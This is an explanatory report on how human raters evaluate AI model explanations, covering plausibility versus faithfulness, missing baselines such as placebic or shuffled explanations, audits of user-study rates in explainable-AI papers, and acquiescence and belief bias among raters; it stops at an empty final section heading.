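# Baselines and rater generosity in human evaluations of model explanations

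## What raters judge and what their judgments are compared with

Explainable AI is research into how to show people why an AI model gave a particular output, or what some part of the model represents. An explanation can be a coloured heatmap over an X-ray, a sentence that gives a reason, or a label for a part of the model. Researchers have no set of correct explanations to compare against, so they often ask people, called raters, whether an explanation makes sense to them, fits the case or helps. In some studies, a language model rates alongside these people or in their place.

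Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, studied models that use 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. They broke the models' internal activity into recurring patterns and had a language model write a clinical label for each one. Four clinicians rated the result, giving mean scores between 4.07 and 4.40 on a Likert scale (a graded scale, typically from strong disagreement to strong agreement). The paper describes the patterns as clinically plausible.

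Whether 4.2 is a good score depends on how the same four clinicians would score a wrong label, such as "worsening kidney function" for a pattern that tracks blood sugar. It is decent evidence that the labels are right if wrong labels score around 2, but almost no evidence if wrong labels score 4, because the clinicians then approve of almost any plausible label.

Rater generosity is raters' tendency to approve explanations that carry no information about the thing explained. The term applies whatever the cause. One possible cause is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Researchers can protect against rater generosity by including a baseline, a condition to compare with the explanation under test. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers and found that most of the user studies in them lack a baseline.

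### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a hospital runs a model that takes in a patient's record, hour by hour, and puts out a risk of death. One patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, has been climbing since the second night, and the model's output is "high risk". A doctor who wants to know why could get any of these:

- A **feature attribution** scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. Here it would be a heatmap, a grid of hours against measurements, with the creatinine readings of the second night in dark red.
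- A **written reason** is a sentence or two: "The risk is high because the patient's kidney function got worse overnight."
- A **reasoning trace** is the text that a language model writes on its way to an answer. It might note that creatinine has doubled, then that urine output has dropped, then that both point to kidney failure, and end with "high risk".
- A **feature description** is a label for a part of the model, such as "active when kidney function is getting worse". It concerns the model in general and no single patient.

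*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise treats highlighted words, written reasons and chains of thought (reasoning traces) as separate kinds of explanation. A written reason often comes after the output, while a trace often comes before it and so could, at least in principle, have shaped it. According to Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, feature attributions are among the most common explanations, and LIME and SHAP are well-known methods for producing them.

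The word "feature" has two meanings here. In a feature attribution, it means a part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a blood reading. In a feature description, it means a part of the model, which in recent work often comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that takes this list as its input. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as a network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce its input with only a few of its neurons active. The hidden layer's units, called features, outnumber the activations in the list. There are often tens of thousands of them, but nearly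 all are zero for any one word.

Training rewards the SAE for accurate reconstruction and sparsity but not for meaning, so its features have no labels. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect passages on which the feature is active, and have a language model describe what the passages have in common. A language model can then use the description to predict on which other passages the feature is active, and its success rate gives an automated interpretability score. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and that, when researchers turn it up, makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". "Cats" correctly describes what activates the feature and "affectionate words" what it makes the model write, so even an honest and careful rater may approve two different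 labels for it.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A heatmap that convinces a kidney specialist may still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models and adds that a plausible explanation seems logical to its audience whether or not it is correct.

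Suppose the hospital's model has learned to use the times of blood tests rather than their results. Staff order tests at 3 a.m. for patients they are worried about, so the timing alone predicts death fairly well. A heatmap that highlights the creatinine values would then be plausible but unfaithful. Many clinicians would give a poor rating to a faithful heatmap, which highlights the 3 a.m. timestamp, because it looks like an artefact. Anyone who used the ratings to measure faithfulness would therefore rank the unfaithful heatmap above the faithful one.

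The design of some methods makes this mistake more likely. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a set-up in which a separate component, trained on reasons that people wrote, writes a reason for each of the model's outputs. The component learns what a good reason sounds like, but its training doesn't guarantee that the reason it gives is the one the model used.

Researchers can test faithfulness without raters. Yeo and colleagues measured how much the prediction changed when they removed the events that an explanation ranked as most important, and when they kept only those events. Baer and colleagues, who call faithfulness "correctness", warn that the results of such tests can depend on how the researcher alters the input, and that different tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation. These tests therefore don't provide a definitive standard for checking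 raters' judgments.

A rater usually cannot run such a test. Someone who sees a record, a risk score and a heatmap cannot see how the model produced the score, and can only judge whether the heatmap looks right. Feature descriptions are a partial exception because the rater often sees the passages on which the feature was most active, which are data about the model. A rater could therefore catch a false description, though whether raters do so is an empirical question.

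### What studies measure

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, sorted 97 papers with user studies by what they measured: trust, understanding, usability, and the joint performance of human and AI. For this report, it matters more how much a rater's generosity can affect each measure.

Ratings leave the most room for generosity, because the researcher has no fact that would show a 4 or a "yes" to be wrong. The rater reads a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm" and marks a level of agreement, or fills in a questionnaire about satisfaction. Baer and colleagues point out that one widely used questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, still lacks psychometric validation. In the usual procedure for neurons and SAE features, described in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues,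 2025), raters see the inputs that most activated the unit, together with one or more descriptions, and judge how well the two match. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters had to come up with a description themselves and then answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the feature was interpretable.

Studies measure trust through self-reports, again using a questionnaire or a single statement, or through observation, commonly as the share of cases in which people go along with the model's decision. Courtesy is less likely to inflate observed trust because it is measured from behaviour. But a persuasive explanation can raise observed trust even where the model is wrong, so some studies measure agreement with wrong decisions separately and count a high rate as overtrust.

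Raters who tend to approve whatever they are shown cannot do so when they must choose between two explanations. But one explanation always wins, as Rong and colleagues note of all comparisons between methods, and winning does not show whether it is useful.

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output, and their predictions can be wrong. Baer and colleagues built an unusually clean version with 200 participants. Each participant saw a curve with a heatmap over it and predicted whether a simulated AI would put the curve in class A or class B. Participants learned the AI's answer after each of 20 training trials but got no feedback in the 20 test trials. A particular peak in the curve meant A and a particular valley meant B, but every curve also had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to tell which one counted. The heatmap marked only the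 feature's location, so nobody could read the class from the heatmap alone. The two classes were equally common, so guessing would get half of the answers right on average.

Other tasks of this kind ask people which inputs the model uses, how its output would change if one input changed, or on which cases it will fail. The equivalent task for feature descriptions is to predict when the feature will be active. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read a neuron's description and a passage, then marked on a four-point scale whether the neuron would be active on that passage. Half of the 30 passages were positive cases and half were negative.

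An evaluation needs a comparison even when the raters' task has a right answer. Clinicians who guess whether the hospital's model will output "high risk" can probably get many cases right by looking at how ill the patient is. Researchers can therefore learn little from an accuracy of 80% with the heatmap unless they also measure accuracy without it.

Task performance measures whether people do their job better with an explanation, such as whether doctors who see the heatmap identify more of the patients who are in danger, or identify them faster. This measure is the closest to an explanation's purpose but also the least direct, because a doctor can score well by following an accurate model and ignoring the heatmap.

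### What the explanation has to beat

Suppose the hospital tests a heatmap with the caption "Risk is high mainly because of creatinine, hours 30 to 40." The caption names the readings with the most weight, and clinicians like the explanation. The baselines below run roughly from weakest to strictest.

| Baseline | What the clinicians see for comparison | Rival account that a win rules out |
|---|---|---|
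| None | Nothing | None |
| No explanation | The record and the risk score alone | The cases were easy, or the score did all the work |
| Placebic explanation | The caption "Risk is high because the model's analysis of the record found a high risk" | Any sentence in the form of a reason would have done |
| Random explanation | The same amount of shading in places chosen by lottery, with a caption to match | Any heatmap with medical terms on it would have done |
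| Shuffled explanation | Another patient's heatmap and caption | Any clinically sensible heatmap would have done |
| Randomized-model control | A heatmap from the same method, run on a copy of the model with random numbers in place of its learned weights | The heatmap reflects the record or the method, and nothing that the model learned |

Comparing two methods with each other is only a little better than having no baseline. The raters in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* did not know which type of SAE a feature came from. This makes the comparison between the types fairer, but there is still no baseline for the share of "yes" answers that either type received.

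*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) reports that most controlled studies use a no-explanation condition. Some add a condition without any AI, to see how people do without the model's predictions. Both conditions work as baselines for task performance, but not for ratings of the explanation itself, because they give the rater no explanation to rate. For example, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) held the screen layout constant and compared accuracy, confidence and time with a no-explanation condition. For perceived clarity, it had to exclude the no-explanation cases and compare ratings with the overall mean instead.

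A placebic explanation gives people something to rate, which the no-explanation condition does not. Mohseni and colleagues credit Eiband and colleagues with proposing it as a replacement for that condition. They argue that people may favour any explanation over none, and that comparing against an uninformative one could cancel out this effect. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared no explanation, a placebic explanation and an actionable one. It recorded both a satisfaction survey and puzzle scores, so it could show whether the explanations people approved of were also the ones that helped them.

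Random explanations are easy to design badly. If the real heatmap has one smooth patch and the random one is a scatter of single cells, clinicians can reject the random one on looks and prefer the real one because it is tidier. A fluent placebic sentence may well be harder to beat on a satisfaction scale than such a scatter, so the order in the table is only rough. A possible remedy is to match the appearance of the real and random explanations. Baer and colleagues did something similar with their curves, keeping colour intensity, smoothness and general appearance the same in every condition and moving only the highlighted region, although their purpose was to vary correctness and not to build a random control.

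Shuffling heatmaps between patients controls for appearance, because the wrong heatmap comes from the same method as the right one. But two patients in intensive care may both have failing kidneys, in which case the wrong heatmap is nearly right and clinicians who approve it are hardly making a mistake. A wrong option can also be so bad that anyone would reject it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) guards against this in a test that sets a feature's description against four descriptions of other features, drawn only from features that were not always active and had more than ten activations. Random guessing would be right one time in five.

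A heatmap that clinicians rate above a shuffled one reflects something about the patient, but it may not depend on the model. A method that marked every abnormal reading in the record would pass the same test. Randomizing the model's weights exposes such a method, because its heatmaps would stay the same and clinicians would like them just as much. For methods that learn from labelled examples, such as a small classifier trained to find "kidney failure" in the model's activity, researchers can use a shuffled-label control, in which they scramble the labels, retrain the classifier and check how much of the result remains.

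## How often published studies include a proper comparison

Most of the user studies in the 607 papers that Pičulin and colleagues analysed lack a baseline, placebic explanations (which they call "placebo explanations") and a discussion of limitations. Most are also hard to reproduce. Mohseni and colleagues report that controlled studies usually include a no-explanation condition. The two findings are compatible because a controlled study compares conditions by definition, whereas a user study can be just a demonstration followed by a questionnaire.

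Other researchers have counted something more basic, which is how often papers on explanations include any test with people.

### How many papers test explanations on people

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method. They found the papers by searching titles from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked sensible. User studies appeared in 22%, and 23% of those involved domain experts, or about 16 papers. Over the period, quantitative tests became somewhat more common and purely anecdotal papers rarer, but the share with a user study stayed at around 20%.

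User studies were less common in a more recent count. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) collected 617 papers from six recent editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to include a user study. User studies may not have become rarer since 2020, because Nauta and colleagues also covered conferences on computer vision and language processing. When Moshkovitz and colleagues checked one of each from 2025, they found user studies in 19% and 20% of the relevant papers.

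If most of the user studies at the machine learning conferences also lack a baseline, then fewer than 6% of the papers there include a user study with a baseline. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples.

The lowest count comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team worked with a research librarian to design searches of Scopus, a large database of scientific publications. They found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract had a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning", of which 253 also had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic, found a test with people in 128 (0.7% of the 18,254), and found no test in the other 109. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works,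 that they had expected 30% or 40%.

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies that applied explanation methods to scans such as CT and mammography. Three reviewers read the full texts, and a fourth rechecked ten studies from each batch. They found some validation of the explanations in 193 studies (52%) and none in the other 178. Experts or users validated the explanations in 104 studies, and another 74 combined several approaches, most often including expert feedback. Only 10 relied on quantitative metrics.

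### What passes for an evaluation

The 52% in cancer imaging could include very few controlled comparisons, because Fotopoulos and colleagues did not record whether any study had included a placebic or shuffled explanation. In the expert-based studies, "validation" usually meant that doctors judged whether an explanation matched their own diagnostic reasoning, which measures plausibility. The review also counted evaluations that the original researchers had not described as validation of the explanations. Most of the quantitative metrics measured how good the model's predictions were, so they gave little information about the explanations.

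Suh and colleagues criticized many of the evaluations in the 128 papers they reviewed. In many, participants answered something like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" In others, they chose between the new explanation and one that was clearly worse, for example because it had grammatical errors or logical flaws. The yes-or-no question has no baseline, and almost any competent explanation would beat the baseline in the comparison. An auditor who checked only whether a baseline was present would still pass the second kind of study. Suh and colleagues don't give a count for either kind, but they report that 13 papers left out the number of participants and that some used only two or three domain experts.

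Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022. In 88.2% of them, the researchers gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Even when a study includes a baseline, a small sample can hide a difference from it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 64 people in each. If a study with 12 people per group finds no difference between a real and a placebic explanation, the real one may still be better.

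Peters and Carman also found that 68.2% of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. Of these 150 papers, 127 did not justify their sample size.

Practitioners check explanations in similar ways. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people, mostly academics, who had used explanation methods on models that were not interpretable by design. When asked how they had evaluated correctness, with several answers allowed, 15 said they had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 12 had used a quantitative metric and 4 had run a user study. Five had not evaluated correctness but thought the explanations were probably right because they matched their expectations. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality, yet 26 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. An explanation that merely agreed with those 26 could have left the same impression,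 though they may well be right. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

### How search terms and coding rules move the figures

The shares in the table differ by a factor of 40 or more, and much of the gap comes from what each team counted.

| Audit | Papers in the denominator | What counted as a test with people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
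| Suh and colleagues | Any paper in Scopus with a phrase such as "explainable AI" in its title or abstract | An experiment with people, if the title or abstract also had one of a set of phrases | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Machine learning conference papers mainly about explainability | A claim to have run a user study, as judged by a language model | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | Conference papers that introduce an explanation method | A user study in the main text, as judged by a human reader | 22% |
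| Fotopoulos and colleagues | Cancer-imaging studies that describe an explanation method in some detail | Feedback from experts or users, including informal feedback | 28%, or up to 48% with mixed methods |

The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues read only papers that had a word such as "human" or "user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The list does not include "study", so the search misses abstracts whose only clue is "user study", the field's usual name for this kind of work and the term Baer and colleagues use in their abstract. Pičulin and colleagues found nearly five times as many papers with user studies as Suh and colleagues did.

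Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would only raise the share to 7%. This is a reasonable defence of their claim that human testing is rare, but not of the figure itself. They also write that, among papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than 8 in 1,000 provide human validation. They could not have known this, because they scored only the 253 papers that their second search returned.

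The 11% figure has a different weakness, which is that few of the language model's answers were checked. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). The answers covered 20 questions, so that is about one check per question, too few to show how accurate the model was on user studies. If it wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers without a user study, those mistakes alone could produce the 11%. The error rate on this question is probably much lower, since it is easier to tell whether a paper reports a user study than, say, whether it is mainly theoretical. The share was between 9% and 11% at all six conferences, although a consistent bias could also produce similar shares.

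Human coders also have to make rules. Peters and Carman classed a paper as overgeneral if it had a single broad claim in its abstract, results, discussion or conclusion, even if its authors were more careful elsewhere. They reasoned that authors have many chances to qualify such a claim before publication. Two researchers coded the papers separately and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.71 (this measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But this only shows that they applied the rule consistently, and a more lenient rule would have given a figure below 68.2%.

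*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) left out "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a person produces what participants take to be the AI's output. The reviewers excluded them because they wanted explanations that an actual model and method could produce, and they acknowledge that this removed several studies of systems in early development. Someone checking how often studies include baselines might want to keep them, because researchers who write the explanations themselves can easily write a placebic one for comparison.

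### Missing controls and false claims

An audit can show that a study had no control, but not what would have happened with one. Suppose 80 of 100 studies reported favourable ratings without a baseline. The audit would give the same figure regardless of how raters would have scored a shuffled explanation in those studies. All 80 claims would be true, though not demonstrated, if raters would have scored it much lower every time, but all would lack support if raters would have scored it just as high.

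Studies that made comparisons give some indication of how often claims fail. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps (heatmaps over images), found that the maps can improve people's performance, but quite often they have no effect or even make it worse. Rong and colleagues found that explanations improved how well people felt they understood a model, but had mixed effects on their results on tests of understanding. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes work with a stricter comparison, in which explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve task performance over showing participants only the AI's confidence score.

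These results can't be applied directly to the uncontrolled studies, because researchers who include a control may be more sceptical of the method than those who leave it out, or may work on methods that are easier to test. Failures are also less likely to be published. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), publishing culture in AI discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially of methods that fail, because such papers contain no new method.

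The result can also depend on what a study measures. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, people were about as satisfied with placebic explanations as with useful ones, but the useful ones led to higher puzzle scores. A study that measured only satisfaction, with no placebic condition, would have had poor evidence that the useful explanations helped, even though they did.

These audits give good reason to put little weight on ratings from studies without controls, but they don't estimate how many published explanations are uninformative. The direct way to estimate that would be to rerun a random sample of published studies that lacked controls, adding a placebic or shuffled explanation, and none of the audits did this.

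### Whether every method needs a user study

Some of the papers without user studies may not need them. Moshkovitz and colleagues limit their criticism to methods that claim to be useful to someone, and exempt research on model internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding. For example, if researchers claim that a feature makes a model write about cats, they can test this by turning the feature up and reading the output, and asking people whether the claim sounds right would add little.

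The exemption has little effect on the overall share. About 19% of the 617 papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Even if all of those papers were exempt and none had a user study, the share among the rest would be about 13%, compared with 11% for the full set.

Tools for engineers are a harder case. Of the 34 people in the survey, 21 intended their explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, and 18 wanted to debug or improve a model. Engineers are users too, so the claim that a tool helps them find faults is a claim about people. Researchers could test it by planting faults in a model and comparing how many the engineers find with and without the tool. A faithfulness score can't replace this test because it measures the explanation, not what the engineer learns from it. Baer and colleagues note that researchers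 had assumed that more correct explanations lead to better understanding without testing this at controlled levels of correctness.

Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who warn that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people already expect, and so penalise methods that reflect the model more closely. This is a strong objection to asking people whether they like an explanation, but a weaker one to forward simulation, where an explanation that matches people's expectations but misdescribes the model will lead them to wrong predictions.

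Studies without raters also need a comparison but rarely include one. Nauta and colleagues collected quantitative tests from a wider set of 361 papers, and they list only five that checked whether explanations changed when the model's weights were randomized. Three of the five also retrained the model on scrambled labels. The best-known version of the weight test dates from 2018, so papers from the first few years could hardly have used it. But about 60 papers compared their explanations with expectations from domain knowledge, which tests plausibility even without raters.

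## Why people agree with what they are shown, and how to measure it

A rater who marks "agree" next to "This explanation makes sense" may have judged the explanation, or may tend to agree with any statement. Survey researchers have worried about this tendency, called acquiescence bias, for decades because agree/disagree questions are among their most common tools for measuring attitudes, as noted in *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions* (Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2022). Research on acquiescence bias gives some idea of how large the problem could be for ratings of explanations. But people also approve empty explanations for reasons unrelated to the word "agree".

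### How reversed statements exposed acquiescence bias

The usual way to detect acquiescence is to reverse the statement. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from the European Social Survey. One random group says whether it agrees that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it. Another group gets the same statement with "rarely" in place of "usually". The share who agree with "usually" should equal the share who disagree with "rarely", unless there is acquiescence, which makes the first share larger. Someone who thinks doctors do this about half the time can honestly disagree with both statements, so adding "not" to the first statement makes a cleaner reversal.

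In a 1999 review of survey research, Krosnick put the average effect of people's tendency to agree at about 10%. Across ten studies, 52% of people agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies, 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. If everyone either agrees or disagrees, the gaps of 10 and 12 points both measure the share of people who agree with both versions minus the share who disagree with both. This is because people who answer consistently add equally to the 52% and the 42%, so they don't affect the gap between those figures.

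Krosnick also cites eight studies that compared agreement with a forced choice, in which the question offers both sides. On average, 14% more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view when they saw the alternative. The oddest evidence comes from experiments with no questions at all. When people had to guess which answers an experimenter was imagining, they guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". (Language models may differ: those that Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested in English leaned towards "no".)

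Hill and Roberts (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, corrected an error in their 2023 article of the same name but stood by its main result, that acquiescence inflates estimates of such beliefs by up to 50%. They had asked people in the United States and China 53 questions, randomly giving each person either the original statement or its reversal. On 52 of the 53 questions, the belief looked more common when people could express it by agreeing. The bias persisted when people could earn money for correct answers.

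In an extreme case, 64% agreed that the FBI director had told Congress about newly found emails in October 2016, but only 22% disagreed with the reversed statement. Hill and Roberts assume that acquiescence raises the first figure by as much as it lowers the second. If *b* is the share who hold the belief and *a* is the effect of acquiescence, then *b* + *a* = 0.64 and *b* − *a* = 0.22, so *b* = 0.43 and *a* = 0.21.

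By the same reasoning, Krosnick's gap of 10 points means that a single wording is off by only about 5 points, while the comparison with forced choice suggests 14. "About 10%" is therefore a rough guide, too imprecise to simply subtract from a rating.

### The dispute over its size and causes

The size of the effect depends heavily on who answers. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) found the error that Hill and Roberts corrected. The survey company had recorded the education level of 14 people as −3105, which distorted the estimates. Without those people, acquiescence was highest among people with postgraduate degrees, the opposite of what earlier research had found.

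Cruz and colleagues repeated the survey in August 2025, with 2,193 people on the original online platform and 3,036 on a panel known for better data. The gap between the two wordings had been 14.7 points in the original data. It was now 11.7 on the original platform and 4.9 on the better panel. The link with education appeared only on the original platform, and they attribute it to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. A weaker link remained among people there who passed every attention check. A study that recruits raters cheaply online and relies on attention checks may therefore have more acquiescence than its researchers think.

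Acquiescence can also create or hide relationships between measures. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests in which acquiescence could severely distort the strength of a relationship and sometimes reverse its direction. Suppose a study finds that people who feel they understand a model also trust it. If both questionnaires consist of favourable statements, people who agree with everything will score high on both, and the correlation may reflect little more than their tendency to agree.

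Researchers also disagree about why people acquiesce. According to Krosnick, psychologists have mostly attributed it to an agreeable personality, and sociologists to deference towards researchers of higher status. Krosnick finds more support for low effort. People tend to look for reasons to agree before reasons to disagree, and tired or unmotivated people may stop before they get to the second step. This fits the evidence that acquiescence is more common when questions are hard, when people are tired, and among people who don't like to think. About half of the studies on status have found a link. Personality probably has some role, since the tendency is fairly stable over a few months, though much less so over four years.

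Researchers first thought of acquiescence as a tendency to agree with items that people are at a loss to answer, as Messick (1966) recalls in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* also interprets it as a response to uncertainty. It reports that acquiescence had a major effect on scales of authoritarian attitudes, whose statements were ambiguous and all scored agreement in the same direction, but not on the MMPI, a widely used personality test.

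Forms for rating explanations can have the same problem as those authoritarianism scales. Raters usually can't check a statement such as "This explanation shows why the model gave its answer", and people tend to agree when they are unsure. If every statement on the form is favourable, that tendency will raise the score.

### Questions that do not ask for agreement

An item-specific question offers answers that describe what is being asked about. Instead of rating their agreement with "Doctors usually discuss a treatment", people choose how often doctors do this, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". For a heatmap, the question might be "How much of the model's decision does this account for?", with answers from "none" to "all".

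Saris and colleagues compared the formats by estimating how much of the variation in people's answers reflected the opinion in question, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two questions about doctors, the average across 14 countries was about 0.75 with item-specific answers and between 0.18 and 0.40 with agree/disagree answers. For a third question, about whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, the item-specific version scored only 0.21, no better than the other versions, perhaps because patients can't know whether doctors do this. If that is the reason, a better format won't help much with raters who lack the information to judge an explanation.

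Less acquiescence may not be the main reason for the better scores. A second experiment asked people about their jobs. Statements rated from "not at all true" to "very true" did worse than item-specific questions, almost entirely because the answers contained more random error. A shared tendency to agree should have shown up as an effect of the format, but there was hardly any such effect.

Other researchers are less convinced that rewriting questions helps. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) finds little evidence that it improves data quality, and the University of Wisconsin's survey centre (UWSC) describes the evidence for it as more mixed than one might expect. When 200 IBM employees rated car-insurance websites, those who saw agree/disagree statements gave no higher ratings than those who saw item-specific questions. That result deserves some weight because rating a website one has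 just used resembles rating an explanation more than answering questions about political rumours does.

A forced choice removes the option of simply agreeing. Cruz and colleagues recommend showing people both versions of a claim and asking which is more likely to be true. Krosnick reports that rankings usually produce better data than ratings, partly because some people rate everything the same. Once researchers remove those people, ratings are as valid as rankings. Someone who gives every heatmap a 4 raises a method's average score without providing any information about the method.

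### Other reasons to approve an empty explanation

Raters may want to please the researcher, especially if they know that the researcher built the method. This differs from acquiescence because a rater who wants to please will disagree with "This explanation is useless". The rating would still be favourable if the statement were reversed, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that it was sincere.

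Haste has less predictable effects. A hurried rater may agree with everything, but Krosnick notes that people who save effort also choose the middle of the scale, say they don't know, or answer at random. People in a hurry may also respond to the form of a reason rather than its content, which is one interpretation of psychologist Ellen Langer's experiment with people waiting to use a copier.

Careful, sincere raters can still read sense into vague text. In a study published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, what each believed was an individual assessment. They all received the same sketch, which Forer had compiled largely from an astrology book. It said, for example, that the reader is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. The students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5.

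Many of the sentences in the sketch are true of most people, so the students may have been right to agree with them. Their mistake was to think the sketch was specific to them. Raters can make the same mistake with a feature description such as "active on words that express a relationship", because they can find a relationship in almost any passage. Asking them to be more honest or to take more time may not help, since the description does fit.

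People also approve of what matches their own view. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) defines belief bias as the tendency to judge a statement by prior belief and not by its logical strength. In the classic experiments, people assess whether a conclusion follows from its premises. "If all cats are animals and no animals can fly, then no cats can fly" is valid, and it stays valid if "cats" is replaced with "birds", but people call the version about birds invalid more often. Time pressure makes the bias stronger, which González and colleagues consider a problem for studies with crowd workers, who earn more by working fast.

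### Belief bias in tests of explanations

González and colleagues tested whether belief bias could change which explanation method performs best. Their models answered questions about Wikipedia passages by selecting words from the passage. A good model had learned to answer correctly, and an odd one to select the first occurrence of the question's last word. When asked when the Latin version of "Norman" was first recorded, the odd model would select "recorded" instead of "9th century".

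In the first experiment, 123 people recruited online predicted the models' answers. Some saw only the passage, while others saw it with ten words highlighted for the start of the answer and ten for the end. The highlighted words were chosen by one of two feature attribution methods, either plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, or integrated gradients, a more elaborate version. Everyone saw the model's real answer after each prediction. The analysis left out each person's first 15 predictions as practice.

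For the good model, people correctly predicted 84% of answers with integrated gradients, 79% with plain gradients and 45% with no highlights. For the odd model, plain gradients did better than integrated gradients, at 69% against 58%, and people without highlights predicted only 16%. Those without highlights gave the correct answer to 48% of the odd model's questions, even though they repeatedly saw the model answer differently. If the study had used only the good model, as is common, integrated gradients would have looked like the better method.

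The second experiment had 48 people compare highlights from two models and pick the model that would perform better. When one model was good and the other odd, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, a difference that was not statistically significant. González and colleagues then replaced the odd model with a mediocre one that made more sensible mistakes. Accuracy with plain gradients was 85%, but with integrated gradients it fell to 52%, about chance. In half of their comments on the integrated gradients, people called the highlighted words irrelevant. González and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights may still have been faithful.

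These results are good evidence that an evaluation can depend on whether the model behaves as people expect, but weaker evidence that belief bias is the reason. Integrated gradients also raised the share of *correct* answers on the good model from 46% to 88%, so the highlights may have shown people where the answer was. Someone could copy a highlighted phrase without any view about how the model works. The study had no group with random highlights, which would have helped to test this.

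Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, warned that human evaluation could push the field in the wrong direction. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some accuracy to suit its audience. When users have a mistaken idea of the model, they may prefer an explanation that shares the mistake. Methods that produce such explanations then score well, get published and serve as templates for new methods.

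This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the mechanism doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Herman's main remedy is to separate building an accurate explanation from simplifying it for readers. Researchers could first build the most accurate explanation they can, such as a decision tree with 40 levels, and measure how well it matches the model. They could then cut the tree to 10 levels for human readers and measure how much accuracy they lose.

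### Calculating how well raters discriminate

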